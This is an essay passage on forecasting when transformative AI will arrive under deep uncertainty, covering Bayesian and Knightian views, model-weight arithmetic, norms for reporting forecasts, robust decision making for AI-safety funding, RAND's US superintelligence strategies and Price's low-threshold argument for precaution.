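Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that people can't avoid using rough probabilities. Suppose a forecaster says the chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 can't be given a number. They could still choose between a bet that pays $100 if one exists by then and a lottery ticket with a known chance of paying $100. If they prefer the bet to a ticket with a 20% chance, but prefer a ticket with a 60% chance to the bet, they are acting as though the probability is between 20% and 60%. Further choices would narrow the range.

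Similarly, a government that spends nothing on preparing for advanced AI is acting as though the danger is too small to justify the cost. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price accepts that the probabilities used in risk management are often imprecise, disputed and based on experts' qualitative judgments, but sees no alternative to using them when doing nothing is one of the options.

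In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a problem for the idea that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Many people would rather bet on red from the first urn than on red from the second, and would also rather bet on black from the first. If these choices revealed probabilities, these people would have to give red and black each less than a 50% chance in the second urn, although one of the two is certain to be drawn.

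Bayesians usually call this a mistake, because anyone can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on and have a 50% chance of winning from the second urn, whatever is in it. That is a good argument for urns, where the two colours are interchangeable, but a coin toss can't settle how likely AI is to automate research by 2030, because the two possible outcomes differ in more than their labels.

The Bayesians are right that a decision commits people at least to a view on whether a risk is high enough to justify acting. Knight's followers are right that the same probability can reflect very different states of knowledge, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and a person who knows nothing about a new training method might also give it a 50% chance of working on any given task. If the coin lands heads once, the chance of heads on the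 next toss is still 50%, but if the method works on one task, Laplace's rule of succession raises its chance of working on the next to 67%.

### Leaving the fallback wholly open

If a forecaster refuses to put any number on the fallback, it can be anything from 0% to 100%, and the mixture formula gives a range. For a model output of 80%, the range widens as the model weight falls:

| Model weight | Lowest forecast | Highest forecast |
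|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 98% |

The width of the range is 1 − w, whatever the model's output. At a weight of 0.7 it is 30 points, which is wide but still excludes near-certainty and dismissal for someone who accepts the model's 80%. They would have to lower the weight to 0.25 or less to reach a forecast of 95%, and to 0.125 or less to reach 10%.

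If the weight is also uncertain, the lowest plausible weight determines the range of forecasts. For example, weights from 0.5 to 0.9 give forecasts from 40% to 90%, the same range that a weight of 0.5 gives alone.

A range is enough for a decision when every value in it leads to the same choice. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the chance of the milestone is above 30%. With a weight of 0.7 or 0.5, the whole range is above 30%, so the forecaster should take the precaution and doesn't need a more exact number. With a weight of 0.3, the range runs from 24% to 94%, so the forecaster has to find out more or make a judgment about the fallback.

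New evidence doesn't help if the fallback can be any probability. Suppose some evidence is ten times as likely if the milestone is coming as it is otherwise. It raises a fallback of 1% to about 9%, but one of 0.001% only to about 0.01%. Because an open range includes probabilities as close to zero as you like, no amount of such evidence raises the range's lower end. Anyone who wants to learn from events has to rule out some extreme values first.

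Setting limits on the fallback estimate usually isn't hard. The three-part fallback for the invented model came to between 20% and 53%, depending on how its parts were weighted. With a model weight of 0.7, those limits narrow the forecast from 56–86% to 62–72%. Someone who thinks a single number would be false precision can report the narrower range.

### Reporting a model's verdict or a belief

People who disagree about Knightian uncertainty also tend to report their forecasts differently. The AI researcher Richard Ngo contrasts the norm of reporting a model's conclusion without adjusting for unknown factors with the norm of reporting what one believes after adjusting for them. The first suits someone who thinks unknown factors have no meaningful probability, and the second suits a Bayesian.

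Mixing the norms can make people who agree seem to disagree. Suppose Ann and Ben share a model that puts the chance of an outcome at 80%. Both give the model a weight of 0.7 and use a fallback estimate of 20% for the remaining 0.3. Ann reports the model's figure, 80%, and Ben reports his overall belief, 62%. Their reports differ by 18 points, although they agree on the model, its weight and the fallback.

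Two forecasters can also seem to agree when they don't. If Ann reports her model's 62%, she seems to agree with Ben, but after the same adjustment for unknown factors, her belief would be 49%. A reader who mistakes Ben's 62% for a model's output and adjusts it again also ends up at 49%.

Forecasters have a respectable reason to report a number that is less adjusted for other people's views. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026), an essay about planning under uncertainty, usually gives probabilities close to what they believed before deferring to others, to avoid "deference cascades", in which forecasters end up copying one another. The commenter adds that deferring would make their distribution slightly wider and its median later.

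Forecasters can also name the circumstances in which their model would break down. A forecast of "80% by 2031, as long as spending on computing power keeps growing and longer tasks don't need a different kind of skill" gives critics specific conditions to dispute. These conditions don't cover the possibility that the forecaster's concepts are wrong, for example because "general capability" is not one quantity. Still, such a failure is easier to notice when the model is made of checkable parts. If AI kept improving at some tasks but not at others for two years, the forecaster would have reason to drop the concept, even though they couldn't have given that outcome a probability beforehand.

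### What a forecast should state

A published forecast should therefore keep its components apart. For the invented model, an entry might look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The question and any conditions | AI completes 1,000-hour tasks within six years, if governments do not deliberately slow it down |
| The model's output | 80% |
| The model weight for this question | 0.7 |
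| The fallback, as a number or a range | 20% to 53% |
| The all-things-considered forecast | 62% to 72% |
| Named omissions that the weight already covers | A war that cuts off chips; mistakes in the code |
| What would lower the weight | A doubling time above a year for two years running |
| Whether the forecaster has deferred to others | No |

Readers who disagree with one entry can replace it and recalculate. They can also see which risks the forecaster has already counted, so they are less likely to count them twice.

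Few people outside the field want a table. Ord warns that if a forecaster names a year, most people will feel entitled to complain if nothing has happened by then. In the comments, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Some forecasters would now want earlier dates, but the form is good because it conveys an early possibility and a likely outcome in one sentence. Another commenter proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, since American families are already used to seeing college admission scores in a similar form.

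### Robust decision making

Lempert and other researchers at RAND developed a method for choosing a plan when people can't agree on probabilities. Robust decision making looks for a plan that does acceptably well across many futures, where conventional analysis looks for the best plan given one set of probabilities. It has four steps:

1. List the options, and decide what would count as failure.
2. Test each option in many different futures, including ones that seem unlikely.
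3. Find out which conditions make each option fail.
4. Revise the options to deal with those conditions, and test them again.

A water agency in southern California used the method in the 2000s. Its existing plan did worst when three things happened together: the climate became drier, deliveries of imported water fell, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could see that it should prepare for this combination without agreeing on how likely each change was.

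The same steps can help an AI safety organisation that doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose it can fund short projects, which produce results within two years, or long ones, such as founding a research field. It tests its options in three futures, where transformative AI arrives in two, seven or twenty years. The benefit scores are invented, and the organisation counts any score below 7 as failure.

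| Plan | AI in 2 years | AI in 7 years | AI in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short projects only | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Long projects only | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| Half of each | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Revised: mostly short projects now, then a switch to long ones if AI has not arrived after two years | 7 | 9 | 15 |

Each of the first three plans fails in at least one case. Long projects achieve nothing if AI arrives early, short projects become outdated if it arrives late, and an even split is too weak if it arrives early. The revised plan from step 4 passes in all three cases.

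The organisation uses probabilities at the end, as a check. Suppose it thinks arrival in seven years is three-fifths as likely as arrival in twenty. Then long projects have the highest expected benefit if the chance of arrival in two years is below 38%, the revised plan does if it is between 38% and 67%, and short projects do if it is above 67%. People who cannot agree on a number may be able to agree on which of these three ranges it falls in.

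The method can also favour a plan with a lower expected benefit. Analysts often pick the plan with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a plan's result and the best possible result in the same future. In the example, that is the revised plan, whose largest regret is 5. But if the chance of arrival in two years is only 20%, the revised plan has an expected benefit of 11.6, compared with 13.6 for long projects alone. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview, lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact among the common mistakes. This criticism is fair where people have usable probabilities, but weaker where the probabilities are so unclear that nobody can say which plan has the greater expected impact.

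An organisation also doesn't have to be robust by itself. If others are preparing for early arrival, it can specialise in long projects, and the community's portfolio may still do well in every future.

### Planning for early and late AI

*Broad Timelines* warns against two mistakes that robust decision making would expose. One is to pick whichever credible date suits you and plan only for that. When Ord wrote in March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. Anyone planning only for the most likely term would have ignored 65% of the distribution. The other mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which may not happen until transformative AI has arrived. Waiting can be scored like the other options, and it would score nothing in the first column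 of the table above.

Ord's own forecast was very wide, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of three to 100 years. Ord wants governments and academics to prepare more for early arrival, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting late arrival. By 2035 the leading companies, the governments in power and the main technology could all be different, and a plan that depends on who runs the White House today would then be of little use.

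A long project can be worth choosing even if transformative AI might arrive before the project has an effect. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of its expected value, and is still the better choice if, without that risk, it would be worth at least 1.25 times as much as the best short project. If the chance of early arrival is 50%, the book has to be worth at least twice as much as the short project. Ord points out that someone's best option is often several times better than their second best, so some long projects would meet even that threshold.

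Two commenters disagreed about how to balance preparing for early and late arrival. One, who gave a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years, thought most people should focus on early arrival. This commenter argued that work is easier to target at a world that resembles the present one and usually remains useful if AI comes late, whereas long-term work helps less if AI comes early. The other argued that people are hedging poorly against early arrival, because much research on problems other than alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) is done without considering how to solve those problems if only a few years were left.

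The evidence since March favours the commenters. In November the AI Futures Project put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, assuming no deliberate slowdown. In the invented example, nearly all of that range favours the revised plan, while Ord's figure of one in five over five years favours long projects. But people who find the November figures too high still have a reason to fund some long projects, and the revised plan lets them do so.

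### RAND's strategies for the United States

Governments have to choose among larger and less reversible options. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND paper from September on how the United States should approach superintelligence. The paper describes seven strategies, five of which have an obvious point of failure, and five uncertainties: how close the danger is, whether people can coexist with superintelligence, whether countries can restrain themselves, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone can suppress other countries' AI programmes.

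| Strategy | What the United States does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Leads development and suppresses rivals | No country can gain or keep a decisive lead |
| Co-Development | Builds safe superintelligence jointly with China and others | People cannot coexist with superintelligence |
| Moratorium | Seeks a verified global halt above set thresholds | Countries will not restrain themselves |
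| Deterrence | Halts its own frontier work and stops foreign programmes, by force if necessary | It cannot suppress those programmes |
| Acceleration | Relies on markets and competition to produce safety | The danger is close |

The other two are Preparedness, which combines voluntary commitments with the capacity to absorb accidents, and Continuity of Society, a last resort in which some people survive in protected settlements.

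If each uncertainty has two possible answers, there are 32 futures, and none of the five strategies in the table works in all of them. RAND recommends "Freedom of Action", which means spending money now to keep several strategies available. For example, technology for verifying agreements would help with both a moratorium and joint development. Monitoring computing power abroad would help with deterrence as well. Two other RAND publications follow similar reasoning. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) look for "no-regret" first steps. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) aim to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes.

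Keeping options open is sensible, but some can expire. A global halt is no use after somebody has built a dangerous superintelligence. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current US policy is mostly Acceleration. A government that funds research into every option while companies race ahead is in practice following that strategy. So a flexible plan needs triggers decided in advance. For example, talks on a halt could begin if outside evaluators find that AI has doubled the pace of research. By METR's November estimate, Anthropic has already come close to that threshold.

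The condition for a moratorium holds in 16 of the 32 futures, but that doesn't mean a moratorium has a 50% chance of working, just as including extinction in a list of a hundred outcomes doesn't make it 1% likely. The list may also leave out the future that actually happens, as the oil forecasts of 1980 did. Robust decision making reduces the need to agree on probabilities, but it still depends on someone imagining the right futures.

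### When a low probability is enough

For the worst outcomes, even a very rough probability may be enough to justify action. Price proposes the slogan "big bang, low bar", meaning that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a possible loss of $10 billion. It is worth paying for if the chance of the loss is above 10%. If the loss would be $10 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.01%, or to 0.1% if the precaution removes only a tenth of the risk.

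Who should have to prove their case therefore depends on which mistake would be worse. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price thinks people who want to set aside the risk of extinction from AI need a far stronger case than people who want to take it seriously. Price criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* for dismissing such concerns as fearmongering without the expertise to be sure the concerns were wrong.

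The argument works even with a wholly open fallback, where the chance of catastrophe could be anything from 0% to 100% if the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a sceptical reader gives the model a weight of only 0.05. The reader's overall chance of catastrophe then lies between 0.5% and 95.5%, and even the low end is 50 times the bar of 0.01%. The low end falls below the bar only if the reader gives the model a weight of less than 0.001. Being unable to put a number on an unknown factor is therefore a poor reason for ignoring a possible catastrophe.

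The usual objection is that the principle seems to forbid almost anything, since anyone can claim that a harmless activity has a tiny chance of causing an enormous disaster. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". Price finds the objection reasonable, and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But Price thinks it hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. Even the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' debates gave a median chance of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which is twelve times the threshold in the example.

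The reply works for AI but does not solve the general problem, and the principle is not enough to choose among precautions. Delay is also dangerous if, as Cowen hopes, AI would help to prevent other catastrophes, and the same low threshold should apply to those dangers. A 0.12% risk can easily justify paying for safety research and monitoring. Deterrence, in which the United States might have to destroy another country's data centres, would require much better estimates of the risk and of how a halt would affect it.
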